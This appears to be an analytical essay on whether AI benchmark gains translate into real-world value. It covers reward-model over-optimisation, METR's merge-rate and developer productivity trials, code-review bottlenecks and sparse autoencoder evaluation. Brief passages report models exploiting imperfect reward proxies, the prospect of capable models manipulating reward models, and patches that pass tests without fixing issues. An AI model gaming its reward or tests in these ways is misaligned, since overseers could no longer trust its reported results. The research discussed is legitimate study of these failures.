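Gao and colleagues found the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, described by a slightly different formula. Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more comparisons, withstood more optimisation. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early and didn't improve the reward at a given distance.

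The fall in the true reward is evidence of more than ordinary regression, because with independent normal errors it would have kept rising with the proxy reward. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, since optimisation pushed the answers away from those the proxy was trained on. They didn't expect to see adversarial Goodhart because their models weren't capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and they warn that their formulas might fail for models that are.

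*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites work from 2024 that found a similar rise and fall in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. It also cites ways to reduce the damage, such as combining several reward models or treating uncertain rewards pessimistically.

Their own question was how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. In a simplified mathematical model, they prove that the true gain can't be much larger than this:

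σ · √(2 · min(K, log(pM)))

Here σ is the spread in the quality of possible answers, K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Until K reaches log(pM), further optimisation can help. Beyond that point, only more data can raise the limit, and it does so slowly because of the logarithm.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. As they increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, the peak true reward closely followed a straight line in √(log M), which grows by only about 40% over that range. A straight line in log M fitted about as well in some of the tests, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. The gold model again stood in for people, and Aouad and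 colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work.

In these experiments, the proxy reward could keep rising after the true reward had started to fall. Benchmark scores are also a proxy, so a chart of them can't show whether further optimisation has stopped helping. But how far the results apply depends on the benchmark, because a program that checks a numerical answer is harder to fool than a model that has learned to imitate human preferences.

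There is some disagreement about whether more capable models make over-optimisation worse. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) contains a theorem, Goldilocks' law, which says that an imperfect proxy helps an agent with sufficiently limited capabilities but leads a sufficiently capable one to disaster, unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want. Gao and colleagues had expected something similar, but their larger language model's true reward peaked at almost the same distance as the smaller one's, and the gap between proxy and true reward was about the same. They tried only two sizes, both small by today's standards, so this is weak evidence against a theorem about very capable agents. But the theorem also relies on a highly simplified model of the world, and gives little idea of how capable an agent has to be before the danger begins.

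### Measures that survive optimisation

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a sceptical paper, applies a strong form of Goodhart's law to benchmarks. It argues that once developers optimise for a benchmark, the score becomes less correlated with ability and increasingly measures the optimisation process. This is a fair description of some benchmarks, especially those with leaked answers, but it goes too far as a general rule. In the example with 1,000 candidates and normal errors, half of the winner's score is real ability, even though the correlation among the best candidates is weak. The ImageNet rankings are also evidence against the strong form, because they held up on new images after years of competition.

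*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a positive correlation between a proxy and a target doesn't establish that maximising the proxy will maximise the target. It adds that not every proxy becomes harmful, and that stronger optimisation doesn't always make the target worse. The effect depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment. Someone who invokes Goodhart's law against a benchmark should therefore be able to name the mechanism, such as leaked test data, a biased judge or a shared cause that training leaves unchanged.

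Whether a measure stays reliable under heavy optimisation depends on what it is meant to measure. Programmers have tuned chess programs to win games for decades, and the best programs now easily beat every human player. Their ratings still reflect playing strength, because a program gets a high rating by beating strong opponents, and that is what playing strength means. But the same ratings would have been a very poor guide to general intelligence, the target some early researchers hoped for, because chess programs became superhuman at chess without learning to do anything else.

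A measure is more robust when it is close to the target, a high value is harder to fake than to earn, the items are fresh, and the optimiser gets little or no feedback from it. Chess ratings (as a measure of playing strength) and SWE-bench Verified (as a measure of useful software repair) compare as follows.

| Condition | Chess ratings | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the target | Winning games is the target | Maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing patches METR showed them |
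| Costly to fake | Strong opponents punish bad moves | A model may remember the published fix |
| Fresh items | Opponents keep creating new positions | The same 500 items since 2024 |
| No feedback to the optimiser | Players learn the result of every game | Developers can run the tests as often as they like |

Chess fails the last condition completely, but this hardly matters because when a measure is nearly the same as its target, feedback helps people improve at the target. The other conditions become more important as the measure becomes less like the target. Short coding problems are very different from useful software work, so a benchmark made of them needs fresh items and strict limits on feedback to stay informative for long.

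Replacing the problems in a benchmark every month is not enough if developers always write them to the same template, because a model can learn the template. Chess opponents don't have this limitation, because they look for whatever a program is bad at.

Limiting feedback reduces the error that selection can pick up. In the model with normal errors, a developer who sees the scores of 1,000 versions picks a winner whose score is too high by 2.3 on average. With only ten versions, the excess is 1.1. But the developer also gives up some real improvement, unless it can choose the ten with good tests of its own. A benchmark must also publish scores eventually to be useful, and developers can use those scores to decide what to work on in the next model.

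## Large gains on a part, small gains on the whole

The fifth premise is that improving the ability noticeably improves the outcome people care about. This can fail even when the benchmark is sound, it measures the right ability, and the ability has really improved, because most jobs require several abilities and a good deal of waiting. Besides writing code, a programmer has to work out what users want, review colleagues' code and get changes approved, and a model that only writes code faster doesn't shorten any of those tasks.

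### Amdahl's law

In the 1960s the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a computation helps only in proportion to the time that part takes. The same arithmetic applies to a job. If a part takes up a share p of the total time and becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by this factor:

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a job takes 100 minutes, including 30 minutes of writing code. If the coding becomes ten times faster, it takes 3 minutes and the whole job takes 73, so the job is 1.37 times faster. Even if coding took no time, the other 70 minutes would remain, and the job would be only 1.43 times faster.

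Further progress on the same part then matters less and less. Coding now takes only 4% of the job's time, so making it another ten times faster would save less than three minutes. Progress on the rest matters more than before. Halving the other 70 minutes would have made the original job 1.54 times faster, but it would make the new one 1.92 times faster.

The law assumes that the job stays the same, but people often change what they do when part of it takes less time. A programmer who gets code in three minutes might try three designs instead of one, and the time saved would then understate the benefit. She might also spend the time on features that nobody had thought worth building, and the extra output would then overstate the benefit.

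### When the improved part was the last obstacle

Amdahl's law also explains how a small improvement can have a large effect. Suppose AI does its share of a job 100 times faster than a person would, and a person does the rest at the old speed.

| Share of the job AI can do | Speed-up of the whole job |
|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 9 times |
| 95% | 17 times |
| 99% | 50 times |
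| 100% | 100 times |

If the AI's part of a job takes no time, raising the share it can do from zero to 50% doubles the speed of the job, and so does raising it from 98% to 99%. On a benchmark that measures this share, the first gain is 50 points and the second is one point. Someone who watched only the speed of the job might see little change for years and then a sudden leap, even though the AI had improved steadily. So a small effect on the whole job today is weak evidence that the effect will stay small.

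Checking an agent's work is often the last bottleneck. If an agent writes a patch in two minutes and an engineer takes half an hour to review it, a faster agent saves at most two minutes. But if a gain of a few percentage points in accuracy makes the patches reliable enough for the company to stop reviewing them, it saves the whole half hour.

### The first-step fallacy

To use Amdahl's law, you need to know the parts of a job and how long each takes. Nobody knows this for a distant goal like human-level intelligence, so people tend to ask whether AI is getting closer and assume that it will reach the goal if it keeps improving.

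The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel criticised this assumption early in the history of AI, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus took up his criticism decades later. In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), Dreyfus argued that early success is no basis for predicting that a project will eventually succeed. Calling something a first step assumes that the remaining steps exist and that more of the same work will complete them. In 2021 the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell applied the idea to modern AI, arguing that progress on narrow tasks is not necessarily progress toward general intelligence.

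Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared such claims to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Each branch does bring the monkey a little nearer to the moon, so a chart of its height would be accurate. But the climb ends at the top of the tree, and going further takes a rocket, which nobody can build by getting better at climbing.

The example shows that steady progress toward a goal doesn't guarantee reaching it, but it can't show that AI's methods will fall short, because methods that eventually succeed would also make steady progress. A critic who says AI can't reach the goal has to name an obstacle that its methods can't overcome, and critics who did so have often been wrong.

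In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), Papert mocked Dreyfus for arguing that a computer-controlled arm couldn't move fast enough to play ping-pong. Robots have since played the game against people. Bar-Hillel argued in 1960 that fully automatic, high-quality translation was impossible because it would require knowledge of the world. To translate "the box was in the pen", a program has to know that a toy box fits in a playpen but not in a writing pen. Language models now routinely handle sentences like this.

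The critics were wrong about what machines would eventually do, but they may have been right that the methods of their time would not get there. The translation programs Bar-Hillel knew followed rules that people had written, while language models learn from enormous amounts of text. Researchers reached the goal he called "impossible" largely by abandoning the methods he criticised. The critics' failed predictions should therefore count for more when forecasting AI as a whole than when forecasting what one current method will achieve.

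Software work offers better evidence than the monkey example or the history, because researchers can observe the stages between passing a test and producing software that people use. When a later stage improves less than an earlier one, the model may lack an ability the later stage requires, in which case a better model should help. The model may also have the ability but get no feedback on its first attempt, and then a better working arrangement should help. Or the organisation around the model may be too slow to use what it produces, in which case it has to change its own procedures or let AI take over the slow stage too.

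### From passing the tests to being merged

SWE-bench Verified counts a patch as successful if it passes hidden tests, but a project's maintainers also want code that is readable and follows their conventions. To see how much this matters, METR had four active maintainers of projects in the benchmark, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, review 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the benchmark's 500 items. The patches came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

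Maintainers don't always agree with one another, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human patches to review. The projects had merged all of these, but the maintainers in the study accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so an acceptance rate of 34% became an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the models' merge rates averaged 24 percentage points below their scores on the automatic tests, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without it, the gap was 35 points. Holding the models to the same standard as the human patches therefore removes about a third of the gap.

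The maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches ranged from poor style to breaking other code or not fixing the problem. These reasons changed as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed the tests without properly fixing the issue. With Claude Opus 4, many attempts that would previously have failed the tests passed and had only stylistic faults. The improvement from Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality, which the tests don't measure.

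Each model got one attempt, while a human contributor can usually read the reviewer's comments and try again, so METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. METR thinks better prompts could fix many of the problems with style and project standards. The gap therefore reflects some mixture of missing ability and missing feedback, and we can't tell from the study how much each contributed. Organisational delays did not contribute to the gap, because the maintainers only had to judge each patch.

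The review also differed from normal practice. The maintainers couldn't run the project's usual automatic checks, although METR told them that the patches had passed the tests. They may also have recognised some of the old human patches. METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. A check of 27 issues found only one where the tests had rejected a valid patch, and correcting for this barely changed the result. But OpenAI's audit found many more faulty tests among the items that its model often failed, so the true gap may be somewhat smaller than METR's estimate.

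There is no good evidence that the gap between test scores and merge rates was narrowing. Merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, which suggests the gap was widening, but the standard error is 5.5 points. When METR looked only at models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the gap seemed to narrow. The models are more than a year old, and the newest ones might do considerably better.

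### Do developers finish their work sooner?

A patch that needs changes can still save time if the developer can correct it quickly. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a randomised trial at METR. Sixteen developers did 246 tasks in mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The trial randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

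Tasks took the developers 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. METR points out that the best models of the time could already resolve 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, which was partly why the slowdown surprised so many people.

The slowdown most likely happened because the tools weren't good enough for this kind of work, or because the developers used them badly. Missing feedback is an unlikely explanation, because the developers could correct the AI as often as they liked. A slow organisation is also unlikely, since they were doing their own tasks in projects they knew well. Becker and colleagues examined 21 features of the setting that might have contributed to the slowdown, including the projects' size and quality standards and the developers' previous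 experience with AI tools.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. The returning developers finished tasks 18% faster with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower (METR, 2026). The new developers were 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower, so both intervals include the possibility of no effect.

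These figures are probably too low, because the developers who gained most from AI were the least willing to take part. More developers now refused to do half their work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they withheld some tasks from the experiment because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that would take him 20 hours but AI only two.

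Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. With AI, seven of them take nine hours each and three take one hour each, so AI saves 34% of the total time. If the developer leaves the three tasks AI helps with most out of an experiment, the measured saving is only 10%.

Other problems affected the tasks that did enter the experiment. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If the abandoned tasks were the longest ones, the remaining tasks would make working without AI look faster than it was. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, so they struggled to say how long each task had taken. The quality of the finished work also sometimes differed between the two conditions, which a measure of time can't capture.

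METR concludes that developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data are very weak evidence for how much more. It would be wrong to cite the 2025 slowdown as a fact about current tools. Returning developers went from a 19% slowdown to an 18% speed-up, which is consistent with a narrowing gap, but the selection problems make it impossible to determine its size from this experiment. These problems will get worse as AI improves, because fewer people will agree to work without it.

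### A company that doubled its pull requests

Even if every developer works faster, a company may not get much more done, because its developers depend on one another. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer each month. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

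The company met its target in the tenth month. Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Some of that increase may have been unrelated to AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among developers whose AI use had stayed the same. Their preferred estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and the rest of the gain came as they used it more.

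The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it. Two other statistical methods gave smaller average effects, and only one was even marginally significant. The company was also unusually favourable to AI, with no limits on what developers could spend on the tools, so He and colleagues treat their estimates as an upper bound rather than as typical of the industry.

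The evidence suggests that developers didn't just split their work into smaller pieces after the company made the number of pull requests a target. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes increased faster than pull requests overall. Most of the gain also came long after the company announced the target, although developers could have started inflating the number immediately. But none of this shows how valuable the extra code was.

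The bottleneck moved to code review. The company's total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 and its number of reviewers by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company coped largely by doing less human review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
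| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. If the company had still required written comments on the same share of pull requests, and reviewers had commented at the same pace, its total output could have grown only about 1.5 times, in line with the number of reviewers. It grew 3.1 times because the company relaxed that requirement.

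This gap is mainly due to a slow organisation. AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other pull requests by the same developers, after adjusting for size. They didn't go through more rounds of review, which suggests that poor code was not the main reason for the delay. But *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a separate analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code.

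It is unclear whether the company's faster pace made its software worse. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, and neither did bug fixes soon after an AI-authored change. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but their data don't cover outages or how hard the code will be to maintain. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's monthly spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also rose from $42 to $856 per developer, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

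Adopting AI also raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. He and his colleagues note that this is consistent with the slowdown that METR's first trial found in mature projects. Most benchmark tasks are self-contained, so they may resemble new code more than old code. If so, their scores would be a better guide to AI's effect at start-ups than at banks with decades-old systems.

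The researchers could not tell whether newer models had helped. Three major Claude models came out during the study, but developers' use of AI also rose throughout. When they tested a made-up release date in August 2025, the researchers found an "effect" as large as those of the real releases.

### From writing code to releasing software

Merged code is still not a finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers to trace AI's effect through several stages of production. They measured lines of code, files changed, commits (bundles of related changes recorded together), pull requests, the number of projects a developer worked on, and releases (numbered versions ready for users).

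They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier, who was less likely to be using the same tools in secret. They studied three kinds of tool: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; interactive agents, which write code while the developer watches; and autonomous agents, which complete a task alone. The table shows the average increase about half a year after adoption. The last column adds up the effects of all three.

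| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | All three tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | about 1,630% |
| Files | 51% | 187% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 150% |
| Projects | 14% | 26% | 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | 30% |

The increase in lines of code may overstate the real gain, because AI tends to write longer code than people do. But the gains also shrink at the later stages, where code length matters much less.

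Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a formula. If output at one stage grows by a factor A, while human effort at the next stage stays the same, output at the next stage grows by this factor:

(θ · A^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ measures how strongly a stage's output depends on what it receives from the previous stage. With θ at 0.75, a 1% increase in that input raises output by about 0.75%. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more input can make up for a lack of human effort. When σ is low, a lot of new code is of little use without more people to review and combine it.

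If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes Amdahl's law, with θ as the share of the job that is sped up and A as the speed-up. Demirer and colleagues note that the economist Charles Jones derived the same limit for an economy in which some tasks are fully automated. If those tasks account for a share θ of spending, output can grow by a factor of at most 1/(1 − θ), which is four when θ is 0.75.

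The GitHub data suggest a much tighter limit. The values that best fit the autocomplete results are 0.75 for θ and 0.25 for σ. With these values, even unlimited input raises the next stage's output by only 59%. Starting from autocomplete's 228% increase in lines of code and applying the formula repeatedly gives 55% more files, 30% more commits, 19% more pull requests, 13% more projects and 9% more releases. These are fairly close to the real figures, although Demirer and colleagues chose the two values to fit those same five results. The formula also holds human effort at later stages fixed, which they call a significant simplification because developers who save time on coding can spend some of it on reviewing.

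In the formula, the effect of an improvement depends on the stage where it occurs. With the same values, a tool that raised the number of projects by 20% would increase releases by about 13%. That is a larger increase than autocomplete produces by more than tripling the amount of code, because only one stage separates projects from releases.

Demirer and colleagues report the average of each developer's percentage change, so developers who previously did very little count as much as the most productive. If one developer goes from 1 commit to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, but the total rises by only 11%. Interactive agents increased commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active. The effect on releases was 29% for Claude Code but close to zero for the other two interactive agents that the researchers examined separately.

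People may also adopt a tool just as they start a busy period, which would make the tool look more effective than it is. Demirer and colleagues checked for this by applying the same method to tools that don't use AI. They found no lasting effect for GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, but a lasting 23% increase in commits for Docker, which packages software so that it runs the same way on different computers. Docker may have caused some of that increase. The 23% is far below the 109% for interactive agents, but large enough to cast some doubt on the smaller effects.

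The estimated gain for developers in general is far lower. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) describes a classifier used to detect AI-generated Python functions in over 30 million commits by 160,000 developers. It estimates that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United States and that this has raised code contributions by only 3.6%. This estimate covers all developers, not just those who adopted a particular tool, so it doesn't directly contradict the higher figures, but it is a reason not to apply adopters' gains to the whole industry.

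Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the stages where people still have to review and combine the work. These stages remain partly because the models aren't capable enough. People review AI-written code because they can't yet rely on it, and in Demirer and colleagues' theory, the human bottleneck at a stage disappears if AI's work there no longer needs any review. Missing feedback is a less likely cause, at least for interactive agents, because developers can correct the agents as they work.

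The evidence on newer tools is mixed. Interactive agents doubled the effect on releases from 10% to 20%, but they more than tripled the effect on lines of code, so the gap between the two did not narrow. Autonomous agents were more promising at one later stage, raising pull requests by 72%. That is far more than the formula predicts for a tool that only writes code, presumably because these agents open pull requests themselves. If later models can also review and release code, the gains on finished software could grow quickly.

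Newer models also seem to increase the amount of code developers produce. Among developers who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release, the effect on commits was fairly steady under Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, then rose sharply when Opus 4.5 came out. Demirer and colleagues think the better model was the main cause, because early users of autocomplete, whose model did not change, showed no such rise. The comparison is reasonable but not decisive, because working with an agent takes much more learning than accepting autocomplete suggestions. A study by He and colleagues found that output rose with accumulated use, so practice may explain part of the increase.

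Even when more software is released, people may not use more of it. Before coding agents spread, 30,000 to 50,000 new iPhone and iPad apps were released each month. In April 2026, the number was about 100,000. Yet the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly level, and the share of those apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. Total use of new products also showed no increase in Google's Android store or the Chrome browser's extension store.

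Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps are worse or whether people have no more time and attention to give them. People also need time to discover new apps, and the data cover little more than a year of coding agents. If quality is the problem, better models might help by testing and improving apps before release. If attention is the limit, better coding models could produce many more apps without increasing total app use.

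## Why measurable progress attracts effort and credit

A company can count its pull requests far more easily than it can find out whether its customers are better off. Research has the same problem, because important progress, which brings people closer to their goal, may be very hard to count. Legible progress is easy for outsiders to see, count and compare, whatever its importance.

When a speech recogniser gets fewer words wrong, anyone can see the improvement, and everyone who uses it benefits. Another half a point on a saturated benchmark is also easy to see, but it hardly matters. OpenAI didn't raise any model's score by auditing SWE-bench Verified, but it warned the whole industry against relying on the benchmark's scores.

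When a benchmark score rises, researchers are getting better at something. Whether their line of research deserves more money and people also depends on how much that improvement matters and what they could have achieved by working on something else.

### When only one of two tasks pays

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained in 1991 why effort moves towards whatever an employer measures and rewards. Suppose a researcher divides her week between raising a benchmark score and checking whether the benchmark measures anything useful. Her employer can measure only her work on the score, and pays a bonus b for each hour's worth of it. If she finds both tasks equally tiring, the cost of her effort, C, depends only on her total hours, and she chooses the hours t₁ (on the score) and t₂ (on checking) that maximise:

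b · t₁ − C(t₁ + t₂)

An extra hour takes the same effort from her on either task, but only an hour spent on the score earns the bonus. So with any bonus, however small, she does best to stop checking entirely.

Holmström and Milgrom assume that people will do a certain amount of work for a fixed salary, since most would rather do something than nothing. Suppose the researcher is happy to work 40 hours and doesn't mind how she divides them, so she spends 20 on each task when her employer asks her to. If the employer offers a bonus for the score, she works 50 hours, all on the score. Let t₁ and t₂ be the hours she spends on each task. If the value of her work is √(t₁ · t₂), because a score is worthless when nobody knows what it means, that value falls from 20 to zero even though she works harder. If the value is t₁ + t₂, it rises from 40 to 50. When the unmeasured task is essential, paying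 no bonus can be the best policy, even if the employer can measure the other task perfectly. Holmström and Milgrom applied this to proposals to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores.

Most researchers care whether their work is useful, which gives them a reason to do work that benchmarks don't measure. But publications, grants and job offers reward measurable progress. A reviewer can compare two numbers in a table within a minute, while it may take years to find out whether a new way of thinking about a problem was any good. Numbers also make credit easy to assign, because everyone can see who raised the score and by how much.

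One remedy in Holmström and Milgrom's paper is to split the work into separate jobs. If some people do only measurable tasks and others do only unmeasurable ones, a bonus for the first group doesn't draw effort away from the second group's work.

### Training and testing favour the same work

AI research also has a selection effect that would exist even if nobody cared about credit. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeded. This works best when software can check each attempt quickly and cheaply, and most benchmarks also rely on automatic checking. The work that is easiest to train on is therefore also the easiest to test, and it makes up a larger share of benchmarks than of most people's jobs.

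Suppose software can check 30% of office work but 80% of the items in a benchmark of office work. Suppose also that reinforcement learning raises a model's success rate from 40% to 90% on checkable tasks and from 40% to 50% on the rest. The benchmark score then rises from 40% to 82%, while the success rate on office work rises from 40% to 62%. The gain on the benchmark is nearly twice the gain on the work, even though no answers leaked and the developer may never have looked at the benchmark. Unlike Goodhart's law, this distortion doesn't require anyone to optimise the measure.

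A November 2026 essay in the newsletter Understanding AI compares the situation to the gap between simulation and reality in robotics. The start-up Figure trained a robot to walk in a simulation, where it gathered years' worth of practice in a few hours, and the real robot could then walk without any changes. A floor is easy to simulate because it stays where it is. Hammering a nail is much harder to learn this way because the simulation has to reproduce all the forces between hand and hammer, and with slight errors the robot may learn a technique that fails on a real nail.

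The essay compares programming to walking because a programming language has exact rules and code behaves the same way in training as in actual use. Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, has made mathematics similar. But nearly every office job involves dealing with other people, whom nobody knows how to simulate well. This, the author argues, is why AI has changed programming and mathematics so much more than law or sales, and he or she doubts that AI agents will take over those other professions in 2027. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, complains that the industry bases its public leaderboards on work it can measure, then sells its models to people whose work it can't measure.

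Checkability may not fully explain progress in programming, since models can also learn from an enormous supply of public code. Models have also improved at work that software can't grade. The best score on GDPval, whose original tests relied on expert judges, rose to more than 85% within about a year of its release. But GDPval gives models the context for each task, which leaves out the dealings with other people that are hardest to simulate.

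### Sparse autoencoders and the score that improved

Interpretability researchers try to work out what is happening inside a neural network, and their work on sparse autoencoders is a good example of effort following a legible number. As a language model reads text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A single number rarely means much by itself, because the model spreads each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that tries to rewrite the list as a combination of a few recognisable concepts. The basic design has two steps:

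h = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂h + b₂

Here x is the list of activations. The first step turns it into a longer list, h, whose entries are called latents. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and in a good SAE nearly all the latents are zero for any given piece of text. One latent might be active only when the text mentions France. The second step uses the active latents to produce x̂, a reconstruction of the original activations. The W's and b's are numbers that the SAE learns by minimising:

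‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty for using many latents, and λ sets how much it counts.

Nobody has a list of the true concepts inside a language model, so researchers can't check a sparse autoencoder (SAE) against the right answers. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) write in *SAEBench* that most new designs aimed to reconstruct the model's activations more accurately with a given number of active latents. One way to measure reconstruction quality is to replace the model's activations with the SAE's version and see how much worse the model predicts text. If its prediction error is normally 2.0, rises to 10.0 when the activations are set to zero, and is 2.4 with the reconstruction, the SAE has recovered (10 − 2.4) / (10 − 2), or 95%, of the lost performance.

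*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that newer SAE designs reconstruct better at the same sparsity, but warns that this may not be a great proxy for performance on the tasks people care about.

Judging a sparse autoencoder (SAE) by its reconstruction and sparsity can mislead. An SAE with unlimited latents could give every possible pattern of activations its own latent. It would reconstruct everything perfectly with one active latent at a time, but it would explain nothing. A subtler problem, called feature absorption, occurs in real SAEs. Every pig is a mammal, so text about a pig should activate both a "pig" latent and a "mammal" latent. An SAE can instead learn "pig" and "mammal except pig", so that only one of them activates. This improves sparsity, but anyone who uses the second latent to find mentions of mammals will miss mentions of pigs.

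Karvonen and colleagues compared more than 200 SAEs, covering seven designs, on eight metrics. One metric tests whether a single latent is enough to detect a concept. Another tests whether changing latents can make a model say that Paris is in Japan while it still says that Parisians speak French. The Matryoshka design, which learns broad and narrow concepts at the same time, was slightly worse than the leading designs at reconstruction for a given sparsity, but it was the best on five of the eight metrics over the usual range of sparsity. Making SAEs larger generally improved reconstruction, but in most designs it made them worse at keeping separate concepts apart. Researchers who looked only at reconstruction would have passed over Matryoshka and missed this drawback of larger SAEs.

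### Asking for something useful

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a different kind of test. They reasoned that if SAEs were eventually going to help with ambitious goals, such as catching a deceptive model, then SAEs should already make something new possible. They tested SAEs on detecting harmful requests, including those disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules.

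Smith and colleagues compared the SAE with a linear probe, a classifier that needs little compute and learns a weighted sum of all the activations from labelled examples. They thought the SAE might do better on unfamiliar jailbreaks, because a classifier that uses only a few meaningful latents should be less likely to learn accidental patterns. They trained both kinds of classifier on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others from different sources, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training.

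The linear probe was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A classifier using one SAE latent couldn't fit the training examples. With about 20 latents, it handled familiar prompts well but did clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, and training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe that used the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations also did worse, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information.

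Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, that simple methods could match SAEs even at tasks where SAEs had seemed promising, such as finding accidental patterns in a dataset. Smith and colleagues made basic SAE research a lower priority and speculated that the field had invested too much in it.

Their test could reveal that a method from outside SAE research works better than any SAE and takes little compute. Reconstruction scores could not reveal this because they compare new SAEs with old ones, so they can keep improving even if the other method is better.

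The programme has a reasonable defence. Harmful intent is only one task, and Smith and colleagues accept that the language model may not represent it as a single concept, in which case the SAE should not have a latent for it. A linear probe also needs labelled examples, so someone must already know what to look for. SAEs may be more useful for exploring a model when nobody knows what to look for. Smith and colleagues had a small success with this when they learned from SAE latents that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, for example in ending with brackets. The probes could have relied on that difference, although the team thinks it could probably have found it without SAEs.

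Requiring research to be useful today is also harsh. Neural networks performed worse than other methods on many tasks for years before their success on ImageNet in 2012, and a funder who applied this rule in 2005 might have abandoned them. Smith and colleagues wanted some work on SAEs to continue, with less of it on the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity and more on known flaws. They saw Matryoshka's progress on feature absorption as encouraging.

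The replacement metrics have since been found to have faults too. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six metrics from SAEBench, which he had helped develop. Scores on two metrics meant to measure how cleanly an SAE separates concepts can fall during training, which would mean that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. Both were among the five metrics on which Matryoshka had done best, so the evidence for that design is now weaker. Chanin also compared four similar versions of Matryoshka, and on several metrics the best version changed with the random starting point of training.

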